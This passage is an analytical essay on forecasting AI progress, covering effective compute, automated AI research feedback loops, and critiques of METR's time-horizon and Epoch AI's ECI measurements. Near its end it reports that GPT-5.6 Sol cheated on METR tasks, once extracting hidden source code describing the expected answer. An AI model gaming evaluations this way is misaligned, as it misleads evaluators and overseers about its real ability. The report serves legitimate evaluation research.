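Only three model families had enough data, all versions of Meta's LLaMA with four models each. Estimated progress was about 4x a year from LLaMA 2 alone and about 20x from LLaMA 3.1, and the full range of estimates ran from 1x (no progress) to 50x. Ho and colleagues also used the same k at every scale. They acknowledged that better algorithms might change k, so that progress could be faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but said they lacked the data to test this. Their method therefore addresses part of Whitfill's objection but not the objection from scale dependence.

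### Is it compute, algorithms or data?

Some machine learning researchers think forecasters misidentify what has been driving progress. Beren Millidge argued in a 2025 essay that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Developers have learned to filter web text, and they now spend heavily on data for the later stages of training. Measuring algorithmic progress as a residual doesn't separate better data from better algorithms, since both let a developer get more from the same compute.

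Gundlach and colleagues' survey of earlier work found mixed evidence. The team that built one carefully filtered dataset reported that it let models train about ten times as efficiently, but most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. Some of the most useful methods hardly appear in these measurements. Training models to follow instructions made them far more useful without making the initial training more efficient. By one estimate, the change to reasoning models was worth roughly a tenfold increase in training compute, but each answer took much more compute to produce.

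The LSTM experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress depends on compute. By contrast, Millidge's argument implies that forecasters give compute too much credit if they regard progress as mainly a matter of scale. The two positions are compatible, because a better dataset may also help a larger model more.

The distinction matters because data may not improve as steadily as compute grows. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering web text was probably a one-time gain. Data for later training may be easier to expand, and AI systems might help produce it.

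### When the convention is good enough

Effective compute still has a reasonable defence. Cunningham and colleagues note that the relationship between compute and capability has been close to log-linear over many orders of magnitude. If compute keeps growing at its past rate, the algorithmic gains that depend on it will keep arriving too. A forecaster can then estimate where the frontier will be in three years without correctly separating the contributions of compute and algorithms, though the separation starts to matter when compute growth slows.

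Suppose compute has been growing 4x a year and measured algorithmic progress has been 3x a year. The table shows the yearly growth in effective compute under two extreme assumptions. In the middle column, algorithmic gains don't depend on scale at all, and in the last column they come entirely from scale.

| Growth in training compute | Gains independent of scale | Gains entirely dependent on scale |
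|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | 12x | 12x |
| 2x a year | 6x | 3.5x |
| None | 3x | None |

Past data from the frontier can't show which column is right, because compute grew quickly throughout. Yet forecasters regularly make claims about the bottom row. Ho and colleagues calculated that if training compute stayed fixed, better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 units of capability a year on their scale, more than half the frontier's actual rate of 0.55. That calculation is valid only if the gains from better algorithms don't depend on scale.

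### If AI does the research

The bottom row matters most in forecasts where AI takes over AI research. In these scenarios, progress accelerates over months, too quickly for companies to build many new data centres, so nearly all of it has to come from better software. The formula C = A × T allows this, because effective compute rises a thousandfold on the same chips if automated researchers make algorithms a thousand times as efficient.

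Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here an algorithm helps only if there is enough compute to use it. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 while T stays at 10 leaves capability at 100, but the usual formula would give 10,000. The true relationship is presumably between the two.

They also offer the reply that researchers may have discovered algorithms that work best at large scale because their employers kept buying more chips. A company with a fixed supply of chips, or an AI system told to improve itself without more compute, would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. The reply is plausible, but nobody has tested it. The slow progress at small scale counts somewhat against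 it, since academics had strong reasons to look for methods that suit small budgets, though they also had far less money than the companies did.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

Automated researchers would also need compute to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs used about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and that most of the rest went to experiments. If AI multiplied the number of researchers by a thousand and they all shared the same chips, each would have a thousandth as much compute.

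How badly this would slow them depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute. This elasticity is the percentage by which a cost-conscious laboratory would change the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. At zero, the laboratory needs the inputs in fixed proportions. Between zero and one, they are complements, and adding more of one while the other is fixed raises output towards a ceiling. Above one, more of either input can make up for a shortage of the other without limit.

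A standard formula for research output R, with labour L, experimental compute E, elasticity σ and equal weights, is

R = [½ L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If labour and compute both start at 1, and labour rises to 1,000 while compute stays fixed, research output rises about 270-fold with an elasticity of 2 but only doubles with an elasticity of 0.5. In the second case, a million researchers would achieve hardly more than a thousand would.

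Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this elasticity in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports their results as 2.58 when they counted all research compute and −0.10 when they counted experiments at the scale of frontier models. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense here, but the standard error was 0.18, so the second result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For the same industry, the first result suggests that researchers can replace compute easily, and the second that they cannot replace it at all.

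Scale dependence gives some reason to take the lower figure seriously. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an improvement that matters greatly at the frontier may look unimpressive in a small experiment. If so, automated researchers could test thousands of ideas on small models and still need large training runs to learn which ones work.

### Two attempts to calculate the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could speed up without any growth in human labour or compute, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. Their calculation follows a loop in which a more capable model makes research more productive, that research improves algorithms, and the better algorithms produce a more capable model. The acceleration sustains itself if each pass through the loop produces a larger gain than the one before.

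They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been growing about 3x a year, so a 1% increase in effort yields a 1% increase in efficiency. They also find that the ECI rises by about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute (one natural-log unit), and assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. Gaining one ECI point then takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, so the loop sustains itself if each additional point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

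Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Anthropic's staff have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. They think the staff probably exaggerated, but also that the effect of each point is increasing.

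The 15% threshold depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues mention two estimates that include the later stages of training: 3.5x a year (Whitfill and colleagues, 2025) and 10x a year (Ho, 2026). The table uses the same formula with these two rates and the reconstructed rate from the LSTM experiments, leaving the other inputs unchanged.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Yearly rate | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
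|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, initial training | 2.1x | 23% |
| 2024 paper, initial training | 3x | 15% |
| Whitfill and colleagues, all stages | 3.5x | 13% |
| Ho, all stages | 10x | 7% |

The 9% estimate would be enough at the highest rate but not at the other three. Scale dependence raises the threshold further, because better algorithms would then add less capability on a fixed supply of chips than more compute does. If they added half as much, the threshold in the second row would be 31%.

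METR's later finding that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic is consistent with a result below the threshold, because AI can speed up research considerably while the company still needs more chips and staff to sustain the acceleration.

Tadepalli, an economist at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, separates two ways in which AI can contribute to research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. A self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve quickly enough, because if only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to be spread across more tasks.

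Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a return on research that has to exceed one. The central estimate for capability is 3.45, well above one, but it relies on METR's time horizons and on a curve fitted to only 15 tasks longer than four hours. The central estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both requirements held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with randomly varied inputs. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the input ranges came from a few inconsistent published estimates.

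Learning the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all the other inputs would remove 24%. Tadepalli averaged four estimates of the rate. Tadepalli gave half the weight to the falling cost of running models, because that cost determines how many automated researchers a company can afford, and one sixth to the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale, which were only 2.6x over eleven years. If efficiency improved only at that slower rate, the return would be about 0.1 instead of 1.07, and the acceleration would quickly die out. The slower rate may be far too low, because it describes the cost of training models rather than running them.

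The model leaves out experimental compute, although Tadepalli considers it one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Including it as another essential input would lower the 49%. The model also gives little weight to AI that chooses research directions better than any human, and giving this more weight could raise the figure.

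## What the capability scales measure

Cunningham and colleagues asked how much each extra ECI point would have to add to research productivity, and Tadepalli's estimate for capability relied on METR's time horizons. Calculations like these work best if an ECI point, or a doubling of the time horizon, represents the same amount of progress wherever it falls on the scale. Whether it does depends on how researchers build the scale.

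### Rankings, intervals and ratios

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing positions in a race, for example, show who came first but not by how much. On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as one from 20 to 30. But zero degrees Celsius is an arbitrary point, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Ratio scales, such as minutes and metres, have a true zero, and it makes sense to call one quantity twice another only on a scale of this kind.

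Suppose four AI models appear a year apart, each better than the last, and a forecaster rates them 1, 2, 4 and 8. Progress looks exponential. But if she knows only their order, she could just as well have rated them 1, 2, 3 and 4, which would make progress look steady, or 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, which would make it look like it was slowing. She needs an interval scale to claim that progress is speeding up, and a ratio scale to claim that capability doubles every few months.

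Minutes measure time on a ratio scale, so twenty minutes is twice as long as ten. Critics and defenders of METR's chart disagree about whether an AI that can do tasks that take a person twenty minutes is also twice as capable as one that can do only ten-minute tasks.

### From task results to a time horizon

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. For each model, METR fits the equation

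logit p = α − β log2(t)

where t is the task's length in minutes and p is the model's chance of success. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

When p is 0.5, the logit is zero, so log2(t) = α ÷ β and the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. If a model has an α of 4 and a β of 0.5, its 50% horizon is 2^8, or 256 minutes. At a success rate of 80%, the logit is about 1.39 and the horizon is 37 minutes. With a steeper slope (a β of 1) and the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be 98 minutes.

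A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average across tasks, and the model's chance on each one can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From benchmark scores to the ECI

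Epoch AI builds its index from benchmark scores, 41 benchmarks in all, and does not use human times. It assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Here α belongs to the benchmark and measures how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

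Most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together. Suppose α is 1 for every benchmark. Model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 88%, which puts B two units above A. B scores 27% on a hard benchmark, which puts that benchmark one unit above B. If model C scores 50% on the hard benchmark, it is three units above A, although A and C were never tested on the same benchmark. This chaining lets Epoch AI extend the index after models have reached the top of the older benchmarks.

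The function σ determines the size of a unit. Going from 50% to 73% counts as one unit, and so do the smaller gains from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95%. Epoch AI says the resulting scale is linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, but it cautions that other quantities may not be linear in the ECI.

Both equations come from item response theory, the statistics that examiners use to compare students who took different tests. METR ties its scale to the time humans take to complete tasks, which makes the result easy to understand. The ECI is not tied to any outside quantity, which lets it combine many benchmarks.

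### Is twice the horizon twice the capability?

Gregory Lewis, then a contractor with the research organisation Forethought, argued in August 2026 that neither measure gives a true interval scale of AI capability. He separates two inferences, one from a test result to the trait the test measures, and another from that trait to what people care about. A ranking can be right even if both inferences are imprecise. For example, a student who gets a higher mark in a maths test is probably better at maths. Claims about amounts need much more precise inferences, because a student with six right answers out of ten is not 50% better at maths than one with four.

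In the ECI, the curve σ determines which steps count as equal, and Lewis says other curves could fit the benchmark data just as well. He considers this a relatively minor problem, since a different curve would change the gaps between neighbouring models but leave the overall trend much the same.

Lewis worries more about the benchmarks themselves. Their designers want tests that can tell current models apart, so the tests change as the models do. If AI progress slowed while new benchmarks became better at detecting small differences, scores on them might still rise quickly. Epoch AI's equation can correct for this by giving those benchmarks a higher α, but the correction assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, only shifted or stretched, which Lewis doubts.

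Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Many of the newer benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and they appeared at about the same time as reasoning models, which are good at those tasks. METR's suite has a similar transition, from very short tasks to longer ones. Lewis suggests that these changes could make steady progress look as if it had accelerated in 2024 on both measures, though he describes the evidence for this as far from conclusive. If the measures do share this distortion, their agreement is weak evidence of a real acceleration.

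Time horizons do have a true zero, so one horizon can be twice another, but Lewis argues that AI capability is not linear in those minutes. METR's January 2026 table gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, and in March Opus 4.6 was at 719 minutes, about 12 hours. If capability were linear in minutes, one version update would have added 399 minutes of capability, more than all the progress in computing and AI up to Opus 4.5, which Lewis thinks is plainly wrong.

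The two figures are not quite comparable because, after publishing the first, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models. Lewis uses the corrected figure of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5, which makes the step 426 minutes and the comparison slightly more extreme.

Lewis acknowledges other weaknesses in the example. Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, and on the 80% horizon the same step is only about 40% as large as everything before it. But his argument doesn't depend on this pair of models, because whenever a quantity doubles, the latest increase is as large as everything that came before. If capability is linear in minutes and horizons double every four months, each four-month period adds as much capability as the whole previous history of AI.

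Lewis proposes that models' time horizons may be growing exponentially because the time a person needs rises very steeply with a task's difficulty. A problem that takes a mathematics doctoral student an afternoon could take someone else weeks of study, but few would conclude that the student is a hundred times as capable. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, a model that improves steadily will have an exponentially growing time horizon. A forecaster measuring the model's ability might then do better to use the logarithm of the horizon, which rises in a roughly straight line.

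METR staff responded to an earlier version of this objection in the comments on *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025. One argued that an exponential link between complexity and time is natural because a complex task can usually be divided into several simpler ones. A shopping trip, for example, consists of driving to the shop, buying things and driving back. The commenter also saw no reason why an assistant with twice the horizon should feel twice as good. Its user would step in half as often, but would face more code, more complicated mistakes and less understanding of what the assistant had done each time. On tasks much longer than the horizon, doubling it might speed up the work by a factor of only about 1.2.

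These replies defend the measurement but concede much of Lewis's point, since they accept that usefulness doesn't rise in proportion to minutes. The remaining disagreement is mostly with people who read METR's chart as a chart of capability in general. A forecaster can extend the trend to estimate when the horizon will reach 2,000 hours without knowing how usefulness relates to horizon length. She does need to know this to predict the effects of a longer horizon, because a thousandfold increase is only about ten doublings. If each doubling adds a similar amount of usefulness, a large gain is spread evenly over the ten. If usefulness rises in proportion to minutes, most of the gain comes in the last two or three.

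Lewis is pessimistic about finding a better scale soon. Early thermometers also gave conflicting readings, because mercury and alcohol expand differently, and physicists took a long time to develop a theory of temperature that let them tell which readings to trust. AI researchers have no comparable theory. For now, he prefers narrower questions with their own units, such as how many security incidents AI causes, and thinks economic figures are the least bad overall summary.

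### Does the method create the trend?

In *How to game the METR plot*, the pseudonymous shash42 raised the more basic suspicion that METR's method might produce a straight line on a logarithmic axis almost regardless of what AI models do. shash42 used only each model's overall accuracy, ignoring which tasks it had solved, assumed the same slope for every model, and recovered much the same trend.

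Suppose a simplified test suite has ten tasks that take a person 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 minutes, and a model always finds longer tasks harder. If the model solves only the five shortest, its horizon lies between 16 and 32 minutes. If it solves one more, its horizon lies between 32 and 64. Each additional task solved doubles the horizon, so a steady rise in the score becomes exponential growth in minutes. Lewis calculates that each doubling in METR's actual data corresponds to about six percentage points of raw score.

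The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that models will gain a task at regular intervals, though, and the trend would break if they stopped. METR's equation doesn't include release dates, which METR adds only when it plots the results. In place of the logistic curve, a METR employee in the discussion tried a cruder straight-line fit, and another commenter estimated success rates separately around each task length. The error bars grew, but horizons still rose exponentially. shash42 then moved towards the view that the choice of curve did not matter.

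The post's other complaints are better supported. During most of 2025 the best models had horizons between one and four hours, and only 14 tasks in the suite were in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved roughly 60% of the tasks that took one to two hours, yet METR gave it a horizon of 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks between two and four hours, which pulled the whole curve down.

METR had also published descriptions of the tasks. Many were cybersecurity contests or machine learning exercises, so a company could raise its models' horizon by training on similar material. shash42 did not accuse anyone of doing this deliberately. The companies already had commercial reasons to work on these skills, and that work could make the horizon grow faster than AI ability in other areas. Thomas Kwa, a main author on METR's original study, partly agrees in a note for METR (2026). He writes that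 companies can train a model on almost anything a program can grade, so it is hard to design gradable tasks that do not overstate what models can do in practice.

### Where human time stops predicting difficulty

METR's equation assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data on 228 tasks in 79 families and 26 AI systems. They replaced log2(t) with a flexible curve, f(log2 t), that all 26 systems share. The curve may be steep in some places and flat in others, but it can never fall. Their fuller version also allows each task's difficulty to differ from what its length would predict.

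They then tested how well each method predicted results that had not been used to fit it. They divided the task families into five groups, fitted the equations to four, predicted success on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. Keeping families together matters because tasks within a family are similar, and a method could otherwise look good because it had been fitted to nearly the same task. They compared their two methods with a version of METR's equation that gives all systems the same slope. That version had already done better than METR's standard version on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy, and both of their methods did better than it on all 12.

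They found that difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the time a task takes a person across most of the range, but hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is, on average, little harder for an AI than one that takes 3 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart. Taking logarithms, as Lewis's argument suggests, removes another distortion but does not correct for this uneven rise in difficulty.

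Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these systems fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves almost coincide. The improvement appears mainly when all the systems are pooled, because most comparisons for a single system are too uncertain to show a difference.

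Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential pattern. Their fuller method also gives each system an ability score based on its results across all the tasks. When they rescaled these scores to fit on METR's chart, the scores matched METR's series almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own time horizons did. They attribute this to METR's straight line, which cuts through the flat region but still captures each system's overall ability. METR's figure for a GPT-4-era model may therefore be a poor estimate of the task length the model completes half the time, but a good measure of its overall ability.

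This partly answers Lewis and partly supports him. Equal steps in ability change the log-odds of success on any given task by equal amounts, so the scores form an interval scale for success on METR's tasks. But the frontier has advanced at a fairly steady pace on that scale, and the growth becomes exponential only when the scores are converted to minutes. The scale also doesn't measure ability at other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks are representative and that human time has a consistent meaning across them. Many critics question both assumptions.

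This result makes long extrapolations riskier. Nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising at the same rate for tasks longer than those in the suite. Another flat stretch beyond 30 hours would make horizons rise sharply after a modest improvement in ability, and a steep stretch would slow their growth even if models kept improving. METR's equation could not capture either, because it assumes a straight line.

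### Few long tasks, with uncertain times

The strongest models now succeed at most of METR's tasks, so their measured time horizons depend on the few they still fail. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. None of the tasks takes longer than 30 hours. By February, METR (2026) already described the new suite as nearly saturated, and in May it added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

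Changing the tasks also changed the trend, with horizons since 2023 doubling every 131 days on the new suite rather than 165 on the old one. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 was still 170 to 729 minutes, wide enough to include the later estimate for Opus 4.6. An earlier estimate put Opus 4.5 at just under five hours, but Kwa wrote that he had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

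In a research note for METR (2026), Alexander Barry showed how much a few tasks can affect a model's measured horizon. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, changes most models' horizons by 5 to 10%, but it reduces Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference comes from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks. Opus 4.5 had failed every attempt at one of them, and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry found no sign that the model had memorised them. With the lower figure, the increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would no longer exceed all earlier progress, so Lewis's example depends on a handful of results, though his general argument does not.

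The human times are uncertain too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. In such noisy data, the tasks that appear longest are likely to be ones whose lengths METR overestimated, which would make the best models' horizons too long. Barry added noise to the data, measured how far the horizons rose, and worked backwards to estimate what they would be without noise. His result for Opus 4.6 was 7 hours 38 minutes, but he considers it very uncertain and can't rule out that the true reduction is zero.

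Other errors have the opposite effect, making hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that the people METR timed could give up on tasks where they were making no progress, and that METR mostly stopped them after eight hours. Since METR averages only the successful attempts, the slowest people are left out. Kwa accepts that counting the failures would lengthen the estimates. METR excluded them because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

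His main reply is that errors large enough to ruin an individual estimate have little effect on the growth rate. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so misjudging the lengths at one end by a factor of two or three changes the slope of the trend only slightly. This reply works well for the trend since 2019, which Kwa still defends, but it is weaker for the most recent period, in which models have moved through a much narrower range of lengths. Kwa reports a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that a systematic error in the estimated lengths of the long tasks, most of which nobody has timed, could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

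### Small choices with large effects

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it estimated β, the slope. Its software had been subtracting a penalty that grew with β², which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most tasks in the suite, so a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised the 80% horizons.

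Barry found a stranger effect of the same kind. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person only a few minutes. When he changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its performance was now strictly better. The original curve was shallow because it had to fit the failures on easy tasks, and because the suite had no very long tasks, there was little data to lower the curve at the far end. Without those failures, the curve fell more steeply, and the model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

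Barry tried several other curves and concluded that reasonable alternatives could reduce the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Most of the changes he tested lowered the horizons, but the results generally stayed within METR's published confidence intervals. He thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of curve.

Scoring can matter more than either. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depends on how cheating attempts are handled.

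| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Each way of treating cheating attempts has a flaw. Counting them as failures understates the model's ability if it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

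METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but because it relies partly on the trend, it isn't independent evidence that the trend has continued.

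## Extending straight lines on logarithmic plots

METR used the long-term trend to judge one model it could not measure well. Forecasters rely on the same trend much more when they extend it into years with no data. Equal steps on METR's axis may not be equal steps in difficulty, but even if they were, the trend might not continue.

### Why an S-curve can look like an exponential

Growth that begins exponentially and later levels off often follows an S-curve, or sigmoid. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

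horizon = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t0 is the date of the inflection point, when the horizon reaches half its ceiling. After that, it gains less each month than the month before. Long before t0, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the formula reduces to ordinary exponential growth, K × e^(r(t − t0)).

Suppose the ceiling is 1,000 hours and horizons at first double every four months. The matching exponential is at 10.1 hours when the S-curve reaches 10, and at 111 when the S-curve reaches 100. At the inflection point, the S-curve is at 500 hours and the exponential is at 1,000. A year later, the S-curve is at 889 hours and the exponential is at 8,000. METR says the error bars on its horizons have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, so a single measurement at the inflection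 point would barely distinguish the two curves.

A series of measurements gives more warning, because the doubling time on an S-curve gets longer as the curve nears its ceiling. In this example, growth has slowed by a tenth when the horizon reaches 100 hours and by half when it reaches 500. METR's data show no such slowdown so far, and horizons have doubled faster since 2024 than before.

### Which part of the line to extend

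METR's January 2026 analysis gave different doubling times depending on how far back the fitted data went. The table applies them to a starting horizon of 12 hours, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The first target, 167 hours, is about a month of full-time work, and the second is about a year.

| Models included | Doubling time | 12 to 167 hours | 12 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 24 months | 48 months |
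| Since 2023 | 131 days | 16 months | 32 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 11 months | 22 months |

All three rows describe the same chart. Choosing the longest window instead of the shortest moves the first date by about a year and the second by more than two.

A short window picks up a change of pace sooner, but it contains fewer models, so one noisy result can change the slope of the line. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that Opus 4.6's estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, the leader two months earlier, but had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The low end would mean no progress since GPT-5.2, and the high end would mean about three and a half doublings in two months. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

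Later results support the short window. In January, Ajeya Cotra estimated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and put her 80th percentile at about 40 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought these forecasts were much too conservative.

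In November, METR published an update with longer tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Astra came out a little over nine months after Opus 4.5, whose horizon was just under five hours. Over that time, the 196-day trend would have raised the horizon to about 13 hours and the 89-day trend to about 44. A 40-hour week is much closer to the second figure, though part of the rise may be due to METR changing the tasks in between. The exponential also applies to work that a program can check. The models were weaker on tasks requiring judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's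 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Epoch AI found some independent support when it fitted eight curves to earlier data and tested each on later models. On the three measures that showed acceleration, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, from the coding benchmark WeirdML, fitted a single straight line, perhaps because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect.

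This was a better test than judging curves on the data used to fit them, but it could provide little evidence about a plateau. None of the eight candidate curves was an S-curve, and six could only stay straight or bend upwards.

The trend depends on which models are included as well as which dates. Zvi notes that in METR's study of Anthropic, the results for public models alone could be read as one jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes the line bend. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any acceleration measured against it.

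OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), puts OpenAI's progress since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year on an internal version of the ECI. That is 17% higher than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, whereas METR found a near doubling at Anthropic. The companies' versions of the index may not be comparable.

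### A slowdown fitted to the same data

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They used 15 models, each among the best of its time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR's original study had tried an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani's fit put it on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

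They also proposed an explanation. In their second model, a language model's horizon is the product of two technologies:

horizon = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

The base term covers what a model can do without extended reasoning, and the reasoning term is zero for models that lack that ability. Each term follows its own S-curve over time, and γ1 and γ2 determine how much each contributes. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, larger models and more data drove the early growth, and reasoning drove later growth as those gains shrank.

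Ge and colleagues prove a more general result about the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially until the first inflection, then more slowly as each component levels off, and then reaches a plateau. With three similar components, the growth rate falls to roughly two thirds of its original value after the first levels off, then to one third, then to almost nothing. A new component could restore the growth rate. The forecast therefore depends on whether researchers will find another advance as large as reasoning, a question Ge and colleagues leave to people who know the technology better.

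The statistical evidence for the slowdown was weak. Ge and colleagues tested each curve on the same 15 models they had used to fit it, a limitation they acknowledge. An S-curve approaches an exponential as its ceiling rises without limit, so it can always fit past data at least as well when both are fitted to minimise the same error. The exponential has two adjustable numbers, the S-curve has three, and the two-component model has at least six.

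They also fitted their simple S-curve by minimising squared errors in the horizons themselves, while METR fits its line by minimising errors in the logarithms of the horizons. Missing a 150-minute horizon by 10% adds 225 to the squared error, but missing a four-minute horizon by half adds only 4. A few models from 2025 therefore dominate the fit, and the early years of exponential growth barely affect it. METR's method gives the same percentage error equal weight at any horizon length, which makes more sense for a quantity that has grown by multiplication.

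The paper reports an error of 27 for the simple S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, but only the S-curve was chosen to minimise that error. Fitting a model to something else can make its error much larger, as the paper's own two-component exponential model shows. Ge and colleagues fitted that model to the task results, and its error was 2,875, more than eight times METR's, although it could have copied METR's curve almost exactly with γ2 close to zero. They accept that such comparisons are unfair and say they meant to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

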